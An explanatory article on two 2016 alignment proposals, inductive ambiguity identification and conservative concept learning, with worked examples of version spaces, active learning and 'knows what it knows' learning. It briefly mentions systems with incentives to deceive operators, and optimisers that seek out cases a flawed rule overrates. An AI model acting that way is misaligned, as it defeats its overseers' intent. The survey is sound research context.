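# Inductive ambiguity identification and conservative concept learning as alignment proposals

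## When training data leave the answer open, and the 2016 proposals

Inductive ambiguity identification and conservative concept learning are proposals in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A finite set of examples usually fits several rules, so a system that learns from examples may learn a rule that nobody meant to teach it. Both proposals address this problem. In inductive ambiguity identification, the system detects when its examples leave a question open and asks a person. In conservative concept learning, the system learns a concept narrow enough to exclude strange cases, so that a system asked to produce instances of the concept will produce ordinary ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, described both ideas in 2016 as parts of a larger research agenda.

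### Tanks and chest drains

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, introduces the problem with a parable. In the story, the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting pictures by brightness. The paper suggests that a better classifier would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask its user about them.

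The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story dating back to 1992, finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the kind of tank and the feature the network learned to detect. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the relevant passage, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), calls the story a "legend" and describes woods with and without hidden tanks. The version with Soviet and American tanks appears in a software tutorial from 2000. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled suggesting, after a talk in the early 1960s, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, and nobody seems to have checked whether he was right.

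The essay also objects to the moral, arguing that a failure this crude is unlikely today. Modern image classifiers usually train on pictures with standardized or randomly varied brightness, and they often start from networks already trained on a million varied images. The objection seems fair and is a reason to prefer a real case.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) documents a case involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the 2019 preprint, the team took an existing neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist looked through its mistakes. Many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax images in the test set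 contained a drain, and the team scored the two groups separately. They used AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

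The gap alone does not prove that the network was responding to the tube, because patients who need a drain may have larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Across two datasets, the model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher on X-rays with a drain, whether the images were labelled positive or negative. The labels may also have encouraged the shortcut. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the labels in the original collection came from written radiology reports and were not verified image by image, and some images taken after treatment are labelled positive. In such an image the drain could be the clearest remaining sign of the condition, so a network that relied on it would be fitting its labels correctly.

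A person had to find all this, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple automatic method, which grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared error rates between groups. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, so the method detected the hidden division. On a second dataset, of limb X-rays, it failed to separate the subgroups the team already knew about.

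### Rules that fit the same labels

A few terms make the problem precise. A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule from inputs to answers that a learner may adopt, and the *hypothesis class* $H$ is the set of all the rules it can consider. The *version space* $V$ is the part of $H$ that still fits every label seen so far. For labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$,

$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

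Suppose a learner can register two properties of a photograph, the type of tank and the weather. There are four combinations, and a rule must give one of two answers to each, so $H$ contains $2^4 = 16$ rules. The photographs in the parable settle two of the combinations. The other two are free, which leaves $2^2 = 4$ rules in the version space:

| Rule | Soviet tank, sun (labelled) | American tank, cloud (labelled) | Soviet tank, cloud (no data) | American tank, sun (no data) |
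|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by tank type | Soviet | American | Soviet | American |
| Go by weather | Soviet | American | American | Soviet |
| "Soviet" unless the tank is American and the sky cloudy | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet |
| "Soviet" only if the tank is Soviet and the sky sunny | Soviet | American | American | American |

All four rules are perfect on the training photographs and on any held-out test photographs from the same two days, so test scores can't help in choosing among them. This condition, in which several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs, is called *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

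Underspecification does harm only under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. If Soviet tanks always appeared in sunshine and American tanks always under cloud, the weather rule would classify them correctly. Once the weather varies, the learner in this example needs two more labels. A label for a Soviet tank under cloud eliminates the second and fourth rules but leaves the first and third, which still disagree about American tanks in the sun.

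The procedure assumes *realizability*, meaning that the correct rule is in the hypothesis class. Agreement among the rules in the version space is reliable only if this assumption holds. For example, a cruder learner that measures only brightness has four possible rules, since each of two light levels can map to either of two answers. The training photographs rule out all but one, and the remaining rule is wrong. Because the learner has no competing hypotheses left, it detects no disagreement and never asks.

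Real data are messier than the table. A fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the chest X-ray test set had no drain. If the training set was similar, the rule "pneumothorax is present exactly when a drain is" contradicts some of the labels, and a strict version space would exclude it. The network presumably combined several features and gave the drain a lot of weight because it usually predicted the label correctly. In practice, ambiguity often consists of many weightings of the evidence that score about equally well, rather than an exact tie between two clean rules.

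### How the problem entered AI alignment

MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already named the problem "Ambiguity Identification" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to find the dimensions that a set of training data does not cover, so that a system can query its operators about them. (The year comes from the technical report's number, 2014–8, but the circulating version cites work from 2015, so they must have revised it.) They were interested in value learning, the attempt to teach a system what people want from labelled examples because nobody can write it all down. Suppose the examples mark happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a powerful system with that rule might build great numbers of animatronics.

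Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, illustrated this worry with the woods version of the tank story, though with the weather reversed from the Dreyfus article. He argued that a similar mistake in a system that learns values could be dangerous and hard to notice, because the missing examples may be ones that seem too obvious to include, such as human-shaped animatronics. He also saw a problem with having the system ask questions, since it could spend its first week on wind patterns and its second on elevation, and ask whether the human-shaped things need brains only after the programmers had stopped paying attention. People can easily tell which of these questions matters, but the labelled data don't indicate it.

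Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed both ambiguity identification and conservative concepts in articles on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing. Both then appeared in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he wrote with Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. Taylor led the paper's research programme, and in August 2016 MIRI expected the programme to take up about half of its research effort. The programme's working assumption was that highly capable future systems would be qualitatively similar to present-day machine learning.

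Besides ambiguity identification and conservative concepts, the agenda covers six other topics: imitating humans, overseeing systems whose work is hard to check, goals about the world itself rather than sensor readings, side effects, systems that stop once a job is done well enough, and incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources. Taylor and colleagues sort this work under two aims: value specification, which means giving the system the right objective, and error tolerance, which means avoiding disaster when the objective is somewhat wrong. They also suggest that ambiguity identification could help define a conservative concept, which would include only the instances that are unambiguously positive. In the table above, with "Soviet" as the positive answer, that concept is the fourth rule, which answers "Soviet" only where all four rules agree.

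### Zero significant mistakes

Much of this resembles ordinary work on reliable machine learning, but the standard of success is stricter. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they concede that this may seem extreme in the settings where people usually apply machine learning. Conformal prediction offers a more familiar kind of guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one about, say, 95% of the time, so over 10,000 decisions some 500 sets could lack the right answer. Taylor and colleagues consider this insufficient where a single error could be very harmful, and they cite "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning as a precedent for the stricter kind of guarantee.

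Average accuracy can also mislead because the inputs may change in response to the system. In an extension of the parable, the Soviets learn of the classifier and start to disguise their tanks as American ones, so any guarantee that assumed unchanged conditions no longer holds. A system that searches for plans creates a similar problem even without an adversary. A passive classifier encounters its errors only as often as they happen to turn up, but a system looking for the highest score under a slightly wrong rule will tend to pick cases that the rule scores too highly, however rare they are.

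The agenda's second requirement is that solutions keep working for systems far more capable than those of 2016. Taylor and colleagues consider a method unsatisfactory in the long run if its safety depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. This rules out much practical engineering, where patching known loopholes is normal and often good enough.

The available tools fell well short of what inductive ambiguity identification required. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear rules, and that their useful guarantees required realizability. Neural networks, the agenda's main focus, did not identify ambiguities by default and were notoriously overconfident.

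*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere had published earlier in 2016, addresses nearly the same problem under the name "robustness to distributional change". According to Taylor and colleagues, it describes two approaches. A designer can make realistic statistical assumptions under which the system generalizes correctly, or the system can detect that an input is novel and fall back on cautious behaviour, such as asking a human. Taylor and colleagues consider the underlying technical challenge identical and say the two agendas differ mainly in emphasis, with Amodei and colleagues staying closer to existing research programmes and their own MIRI agenda surveying broader and less explored topics.

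The two problems may not be quite identical, because novel inputs are not always ambiguous and some familiar ones are. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain is familiar to a network trained on many of them, but a rule that detects drains and a rule that detects collapsed lungs would classify it differently. A tank photographed in snow might be new to a classifier without causing any such disagreement. For Taylor and colleagues, inductive ambiguity also includes cases where the training data are insufficient to specify the correct reward function, which scores how well the system is doing. Amodei and colleagues place the related problem of supervising a system with scarce human feedback under a separate heading, "scalable oversight". Ambiguity detection therefore has a larger role in MIRI's version, where it is supposed to help settle what the system should aim for as well as how to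 classify an unfamiliar picture.

The programme lasted roughly a year. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence sooner than before, and that the institute would put more work into new and mostly unpublished lines of research. MIRI also graded its progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It had forecast a 3 for 2016 in both error tolerance and value specification, the categories that held most of the 2016 agenda, but gave them a 1 and a 2. For 2017 it forecast a 1 in both. The researchers working on the agenda moved to other projects during 2017, "on good terms", according to MIRI's review of that year, posted in November 2018. In the review, MIRI still called the problems highly important but said it had so far found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. It gave no technical result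 to support this judgment, which was about where a small institute should spend its time.

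## What counts as an inductive ambiguity

An inductive ambiguity occurs when the training data support more than one plausible idea of what the trainer meant. To identify one, a system has to detect that a person could have chosen the same examples to convey a different idea, and then ask which idea the person meant.

Yudkowsky explains the idea in the Arbital article *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, using a version of the tank parable in which the photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest are sunny and those of empty forest are cloudy. The user might have meant "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" or "bright pictures". "Bright pictures" is by far the simplest, and a learning algorithm will probably find it first. Yudkowsky wants the system to detect the more complicated candidates too. A person in the same position might ask "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" or make new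 pictures that fit some of the candidates but not others.

The definition needs the word "plausible" because any finite set of examples fits a huge number of rules. Without some such limit, all data would be ambiguous about nearly everything. Four rules fit the labels in the earlier example of Soviet and American tanks, but hardly anyone would collect photographs to teach the rule "Soviet unless the tank is American and the sky cloudy". The version space must therefore contain more than one hypothesis that someone was likely to mean. A learning algorithm has only rough substitutes for judging what someone was likely to mean, such as how simple a rule is.

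### Sharpening the wrong concept

A learner can query the user sensibly and still miss the ambiguity, as Yudkowsky's test case shows. The learner has settled on brightness as the test for a tank. To find how bright a picture must be to count as one, it shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user doesn't understand what is going on and answers "not a tank" each time.

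Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with every cloudy photograph below 0.3 and every sunny one above 0.7. The learner considers rules of the form "tank if the brightness is at least $z$", and any $z$ between 0.3 and 0.7 fits the photographs. It asks about a field at 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.65, halving the remaining range each time, and is correctly told that each field has no tank. After ten such questions the range is $0.4/2^{10}$, or about 0.0004, and the learner has concluded that a picture shows a tank if its brightness is at least 0.7.

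By the usual standards, this is an excellent way to choose questions. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) analysed the same task under the name "high-low game", in which a learner locates a number by asking whether it is higher or lower than a guess. Halving the range yields one bit per question, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide, and the learner's error shrinks exponentially, much faster than with randomly chosen examples.

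A photograph of an empty forest at brightness 0.9 would have exposed the mistake. But all the remaining thresholds classify it as a tank, so a learner that looks for disagreement among thresholds has no reason to ask about it. If the user labeled it "not a tank" anyway, no threshold would fit the data and the version space would be empty. Yudkowsky distinguishes finding exactly where a boundary lies, assuming the basic idea is correct, from noticing that more than one plausible idea describes the boundary.

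The artificial pictures made things worse. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that active learners, which choose which examples get labelled, may produce "weird" questions instead of informative ones, and it mentions drawing the questions from a realistic generative model as a partial remedy. Realistic photographs taken at dusk would probably have helped, because no brightness threshold can separate two equally bright pictures, one with a tank and one without. But a generator trained only on the original photographs might not produce such a pair, because the tanks in those photographs always appear in sunshine.

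### Novelty, confidence and disagreement

Several established techniques flag doubtful cases, and each of them can miss an inductive ambiguity.

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the training data. Researchers often use disagreement between models as a sign of novelty. For example, *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares several models' estimates of how probable an input is. Disagreement about labels is a separate matter, as the earlier examples of a tank in snow and an X-ray without a drain illustrate. An empty forest in sunshine contains only familiar things, but the rules "tank" and "bright" give it opposite labels. A sensitive detector might flag the unfamiliar combination of forest and sunshine, but it would also flag many harmless combinations. It can't single out the combinations that matter because it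 examines only the inputs, and which ones matter depends on the labels and on what someone might have meant by them.

*Calibration* is how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The brightness classifier can be perfectly calibrated on held-out photographs from the same two days, because it is certain and always right. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports a similar case with three real image models, which gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues. A well-calibrated system can also be unsure where nothing is ambiguous in Yudkowsky's sense. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the dark shape is a tank or a boulder, asking the user what "tank" means won't help.

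Active learning comes closer. In query by committee, Seung and colleagues draw a committee of hypotheses at random from the version space, find an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative, and ask for its label. Whether this uncovers a rival idea depends on the hypotheses available. Suppose that brightness thresholds hold 99% of the weight in the version space and the rule "the picture contains a tank" holds 1%. The first question is still a grey field of pixels. When the user answers "not a tank", the thresholds lose half the total weight, while the tank rule loses none because it classified the image correctly. The tank rule's share doubles to 2%, then to 4%, and reaches 64% after six such questions. The most even split then available is between the tank rule and all the remaining thresholds, and a picture of a bright, empty forest would produce it.

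So a large committee would find the ambiguity, and a rival hypothesis with a smaller initial share would require only a few more questions. The learner in Yudkowsky's example fails because it gives the tank rule zero weight, which stays zero however often it is doubled. Seung and colleagues exclude this case by assuming realizability. They also point out that training usually produces single hypotheses, not a map of the whole version space. If every network on a committee finds brightness first, they will all give the bright empty forest the same label.

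The theory of active learning has a further blind spot. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines the region of disagreement of a set of hypotheses $V$ as the inputs on which at least two of them differ:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h_1(x) \neq h_2(x) \text{ for some } h_1, h_2 \in V\}.$$

He measures the distance between two hypotheses by the probability that they give different answers on an input from the data distribution. If $B(h, r)$ is the set of hypotheses within distance $r$ of $h$, the *disagreement coefficient* of $h$ is

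$$\theta_h = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h, r)))}{r}.$$

A small coefficient means the disputed region shrinks quickly as the learner approaches the right rule, so the learner needs few labels. For thresholds on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rules within distance $r$ of a threshold $z$ disagree only between $z - r$ and $z + r$. That region has probability $2r$, so the coefficient is 2.

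Taylor and colleagues liken this to a measure of "local ambiguity", but the probabilities all come from the data distribution. If tanks always appear in sunshine and empty forests always under cloud, then "tank" and "bright" agree on every input the distribution can produce. The distance between them is zero, so they count as the same rule in the theory. A learner can therefore meet Hanneke's standard without identifying which of the two its user meant, which matters once it sees a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sunshine.

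Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, so it can represent ambiguity by returning both "tank" and "not a tank". Taylor and colleagues point out that a conformal predictor must usually do this for ambiguous cases, or its sets will contain the truth too rarely. But a guarantee of 95% coverage is an average over all cases. If 4% of new photographs show bright empty forests, a predictor could answer only "tank" for every one of them, be right about everything else, and still exceed its target. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means the examples would be equally probable in any order. This assumption fails if the usual pairing of weather and tanks changes partway through the photographs. Taylor and colleagues find more promise in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which abstains when plausible hypotheses disagree.

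### Where a rival idea could come from

A system can't ask about an idea it has no way to represent. Taylor and colleagues consider a Bayesian approach, in which the designer gives the classifier suitable variables and the classifier maintains a probability distribution over how much each one matters. Their example is a variable $L$ for the relevance of light levels. One simple way to write such a model is

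$$P(\text{tank label}) = \sigma(aT + LB),$$

where $T$ is $1$ if the picture contains a tank and $-1$ if it doesn't, $B$ is $1$ for a bright picture and $-1$ for a dim one, $a$ is the relevance of tanks, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the training photographs $T$ and $B$ always match, so the data show that $a + L$ is large but say nothing about how to divide it. For a bright empty forest the sum inside the function is $L - a$. If the model started with the same beliefs about $a$ and $L$, this quantity is as likely to be negative as positive, and the averaged prediction is exactly one half. The classifier is confident on everything resembling its training data and undecided on the one kind of picture it should ask about.

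The example began with $T$, but a designer who could compute from raw pixels whether a picture contains a tank would have little need to train a classifier. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right variables is quite difficult in practice, as is maintaining the distribution efficiently. They also repeat a story from computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the types apart with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Few designers would think to include a variable for bubbles. The result also depends on the model's starting beliefs. If the model strongly favours simple explanations, and brightness is simpler than tanks, it will attribute nearly all of $a + L$ to brightness and confidently label the empty forest a tank.

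Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a system might not need explicit rival hypotheses. It could keep one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, and so be uncertain only about the answers. They think useful guarantees might be possible if some part of that distribution were good, but exact reasoning with it would be intractable.

Yudkowsky's article lists other ways to look for an idea the designer didn't supply. One is to block the concept already learned and see whether the system can learn a substantially different one from the same labels. With the tanks, a designer could adjust every photograph to the same brightness and retrain. A second classifier that also fits the labels would be evidence of ambiguity. It might have learned to detect the sharp shadows of a sunny day instead of the tanks, though, and the designer would then have to block those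 as well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) later presented a method with a similar aim, which trains several classifiers together to fit the labels but differ on unlabelled data.

Arbital also proposes looking for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept leaves out. The system would generate random instances of its concept, and a second system would try to distinguish them from the real positive examples, as in a generative adversarial network. Random bright fields of pixels look nothing like photographs of tanks in a wood, so the second system would succeed at once. It might do so by detecting trees, but trees also appear in the negative photographs, so tanks could be what separates the positive photographs from the negative ones, while trees can't.

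Two related suggestions are to draw a narrower, somewhat more complicated boundary around the examples and to look for a concept that predicts them more tightly. "Sunny woods with a tank" fits the positive photographs and describes them more tightly than "bright picture", which suggests that the simple rule has left something out.

The list ends with "Something something Gricean implication", evidently a placeholder. The philosopher Paul Grice studied how listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Someone who only wanted to teach a machine about brightness would be unlikely to hide tanks in a wood. Soares points to related work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues on how people learn concepts from a few examples. A child who hears the word "horse" for three different horses could take it to mean all horses, all horses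 except Clydesdales, or all animals. If horses were a tenth of all animals, three animals picked at random would all be horses only one time in a thousand, which counts against "animals". "All horses except Clydesdales" is an odd thing to have a word for. The child can therefore settle on "horses" without asking. The article tests none of its suggestions, but the last suggestion on the list best explains why people find the tank example easy.

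### Which ambiguities deserve a question

A system that can represent many rival hypotheses has the opposite problem of finding too many ambiguities, because real training data leave a vast number of questions open. Soares imagines such a system asking about wind and elevation long before it asks about brains. If the examples never vary elevation or brains separately from everything else, the system has no evidence about whether either matters, and each answer may be worth the same one bit. A mistake about brains would do far more harm than one about elevation, but to estimate that harm the system would need some of the values it is trying to learn.

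Soares and Fallenstein propose generating questions that resemble past training data but differ along the ambiguous axis. A happy person in a familiar scene, with only the brain missing, would make a far clearer question than a field of pixels. The system still has to choose the axis, and they suggest that it use some of its intelligence to do so, because it doesn't need a detailed understanding of the human psyche to work out that people care more about whether human-shaped things are human than about whether there is a breeze.

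Soares further suggests that ambiguity identification may call for methods beyond learning from labelled examples. A system with a good enough model of people may already have the data it needs to rank the questions, and the hard part would be designing it to use that data in exactly the right way. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, describing the problem as one of motivation rather than inductive ability.

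## Learners that know what they know

For each input, a "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must either give an accurate answer or abstain by outputting ⊥, meaning "I don't know". The definition also limits how often the learner may abstain, because one that always abstained would be safe but useless. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions and so affects which examples it sees.

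Their opening example shows what such a learner does differently. An agent has to find the cheapest of three routes through a network of roads. Three known numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and observes that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations and imply that the top route costs 14, so an agent that trusted them would take the middle route forever. But the true weights are 1, 2 and 0, so the top route actually costs 12.

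A KWIK learner identifies which costs the observations determine. A road with description (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0). No combination of the observed descriptions produces (0, 0, 1), so the learner abstains on a road with that description. The top route contains such a road, which gives the agent a reason to try it, and after that trip the learner can calculate all three weights. With $d$ unknown weights, the learner abstains at most $d$ times, since each abstention adds a description that no combination of the earlier ones could produce.

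### The protocol

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as a game between a learner and its environment. Both know the hypothesis class $H$, an accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks a target rule $h^*$ from $H$ and keeps it secret. Each round then has the same steps:

1. The environment picks an input $x$, which may be the worst possible one for the learner.
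2. The learner gives an answer $\hat{y}$ or abstains.
3. An answer must satisfy $|\hat{y} - h^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure.
4. After an abstention, the learner observes the label, possibly with noise. After an answer it observes nothing.

A run may fail with probability at most $\delta$, and the learner may abstain at most $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$ times over the whole run. Ideally $B$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$, such as the number of features.

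Two older frameworks each share part of this definition. One is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and the other is mistake-bound learning.

| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | A fixed distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When the learner gets labels | At the start, for a sample of inputs | After each mistake | After each abstention |
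| What the guarantee covers | Accuracy on later inputs from the same distribution | The total number of mistakes | The accuracy of every answer and the total number of abstentions |

In the earlier tank parable, once the Soviets change how their tanks look, the inputs stop coming from the original distribution and a PAC guarantee no longer applies. A mistake-bound guarantee still applies, but the last mistake could come at any time, including when the stakes are highest. The KWIK guarantee is the closest of the three to the "zero significant mistakes" that Taylor and colleagues wanted. It is also at least as hard to achieve as a mistake bound, because any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses instead of abstaining.

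### Learning by elimination

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm, which works for any finite hypothesis class $H$ with noise-free labels. The learner keeps a version space $V$, which starts as all of $H$. For each input $x$, it computes $h(x)$ for every hypothesis $h$ in $V$. If the hypotheses all agree, it gives their answer. Otherwise, it abstains, receives the label $y$, and removes every hypothesis with $h(x) \neq y$.

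This learner abstains at most $|H| - 1$ times. It abstains only when two hypotheses in $V$ disagree, and since they can't both match the label, each abstention leads to the removal of at least one hypothesis. $V$ starts with $|H|$ members, and once only one remains, no disagreement is possible and the learner stops abstaining.

The proof that the learner's answers are correct is separate. The target $h^*$ matches every label, so the learner never removes it from $V$. When all the hypotheses in $V$ agree on an answer, $h^*$ gives that answer too, so the answer is right. This proof assumes realizability, meaning that $h^*$ is in $H$, but the limit on abstentions holds without that assumption.

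The four rules that fit the tank photographs make a small example. Let $T = 1$ for a Soviet tank and $0$ for an American one, and let $B = 1$ for a bright picture and $0$ for a dim one, so that the rules are $T$, $B$, "$T$ and $B$", and "$T$ or $B$". The user means $T$. The learner now sees a Soviet tank under cloud, $(T, B) = (1, 0)$, and then an American tank in the sun, $(0, 1)$:

| Input | Answers of the remaining rules | Response | Label | Rules left |
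|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $T$: 1; $B$: 0; "$T$ and $B$": 0; "$T$ or $B$": 1 | ⊥ | 1 | $T$; "$T$ or $B$" |
| (0, 1) | $T$: 0; "$T$ or $B$": 1 | ⊥ | 0 | $T$ |

After two abstentions, one fewer than the bound allows, the learner answers every input correctly.

The limit on abstentions depends on the number of possible rules, not the number of possible inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The owner sees who is in the bar and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times.

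### When the right rule is missing

Suppose the tank learner can't represent $T$ or "$T$ or $B$". The only rules it has left that fit the original photographs are $B$ and "$T$ and $B$". Both give 0 for a Soviet tank under cloud, input $(1, 0)$, so the learner wrongly answers "American" instead of abstaining. It abstains on an American tank in the sun, because the two rules disagree. The user truthfully answers "American", which eliminates $B$ and leaves "$T$ and $B$". The learner will still misclassify every Soviet tank under cloud.

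Removing $T$ alone is enough to make the learner fail. It then has three rules, abstains on the Soviet tank under cloud, and receives the correct label, "Soviet". Only "$T$ or $B$" fits that label, so the learner confidently classifies the American tank in the sun as Soviet. Starting with several competing hypotheses and querying a useful example did not prevent it from settling on a wrong rule.

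Such errors are hard to discover because the protocol provides no label after the learner answers. If the user did correct the first learner on the Soviet tank under cloud, the correction would rule out both its rules, and the empty version space would reveal that the target was never in the class, but only after the mistake. Li and colleagues also require the bound on abstentions to hold when the target lies outside $H$, and they note that the answers need not be accurate in that case. The learner therefore has to stop asking eventually, even if it has no correct answer to give.

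MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a write-up of a 2016 talk on the agenda described earlier, gives a reason to expect this failure. The true model of the world realistically won't be in the hypothesis class, because the hypotheses "need to fit in your head".

Expanding $H$ to contain every possible rule would guarantee realizability, but the learner could no longer generalize. For any input it hasn't seen, some remaining rule answers 1 and another answers 0, so it abstains on every new input. This is no better than memorization, which takes $2^n$ abstentions for $n$ yes-or-no features. A useful class has to leave out most rules, and the designer has to be sure that the right rule is not one of those left out.

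### How many questions it takes

Even with realizability, the number of abstentions can be large, as the brightness thresholds from the previous section show. A learner that chooses its own questions can find the right one of 1,024 thresholds with ten questions, by halving the range each time. A KWIK learner has to take the inputs it gets, so an adversary can start at one end of the range and present inputs on which exactly one remaining threshold disagrees with the rest. Each label then eliminates only that threshold, and the learner abstains 1,023 times, the full $|H| - 1$.

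Noise adds to the cost. The simplest case has a single input, a biased coin, and the learner must estimate its probability of heads. If it could observe the probability directly, one abstention would do. It observes only heads or tails, so it has to abstain $T$ times and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from the true value, the probability of an error greater than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

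$$B(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is 738 abstentions. MIRI's version of the game treats disagreement about a picture similarly: the correct answer is the probability that a human would label the picture a cat, and each human label is one flip of the coin.

For linear rules with $d$ weights, like the road costs, noise raises the bound from $d$ to roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{13}$ labels. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, so fewer labels may be enough, but the bound is far too weak to be a practical guarantee for a neural network, which has many more weights and isn't linear.

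Some classes can require very many abstentions from any KWIK learner. One is the class of conjunctions, rules that give "yes" only when every feature in some set is present, such as "tracks and turret and gun". A mistake-bound learner can answer "no" whenever it is uncertain, and it learns any conjunction of $n$ features with at most $n + 1$ mistakes. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

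*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example in which each rule answers "yes" to exactly one of the $2^n$ possible inputs. A mistake-bound learner says "no" until it makes one mistake, which reveals the rule. A KWIK learner can't be sure that the next new input isn't the "yes" input, so it may have to abstain on $2^n - 1$ inputs in a row. At the start, "no" is almost certainly correct for any given input, but the KWIK learner can't rely on this because an adversary may choose the rule and the inputs.

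KWIK learners for different classes can be combined, which bears directly on inductive ambiguity. Suppose a designer has several learners, each suited to a different kind of rule, and doesn't know which kind is right. In the noise-free union algorithm of Li and colleagues, the combined learner abstains if any component abstains or any two disagree, and it discards every component that gave a wrong answer. With $k$ components, disagreements add at most $k - 1$ abstentions to the components' own totals.

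In their example, one component assumes that the output is the distance from the input to some unknown point, and the other assumes a straight line. The combined learner abstains on the first two inputs and receives the correct outputs, which are 2 for input 2 and 4 for input 8. The first component's point must then be 4, and the second's line must have slope 1/3. Either component alone would now answer without abstaining, but for input 1 they give 3 and 5/3, so the combined learner abstains. It then receives the correct answer, 3, and discards the line. A learner built this way from brightness thresholds and a tank detector would abstain on a bright, empty forest, though somebody would still have to supply the tank detector's class of rules.

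### Allowing a few mistakes

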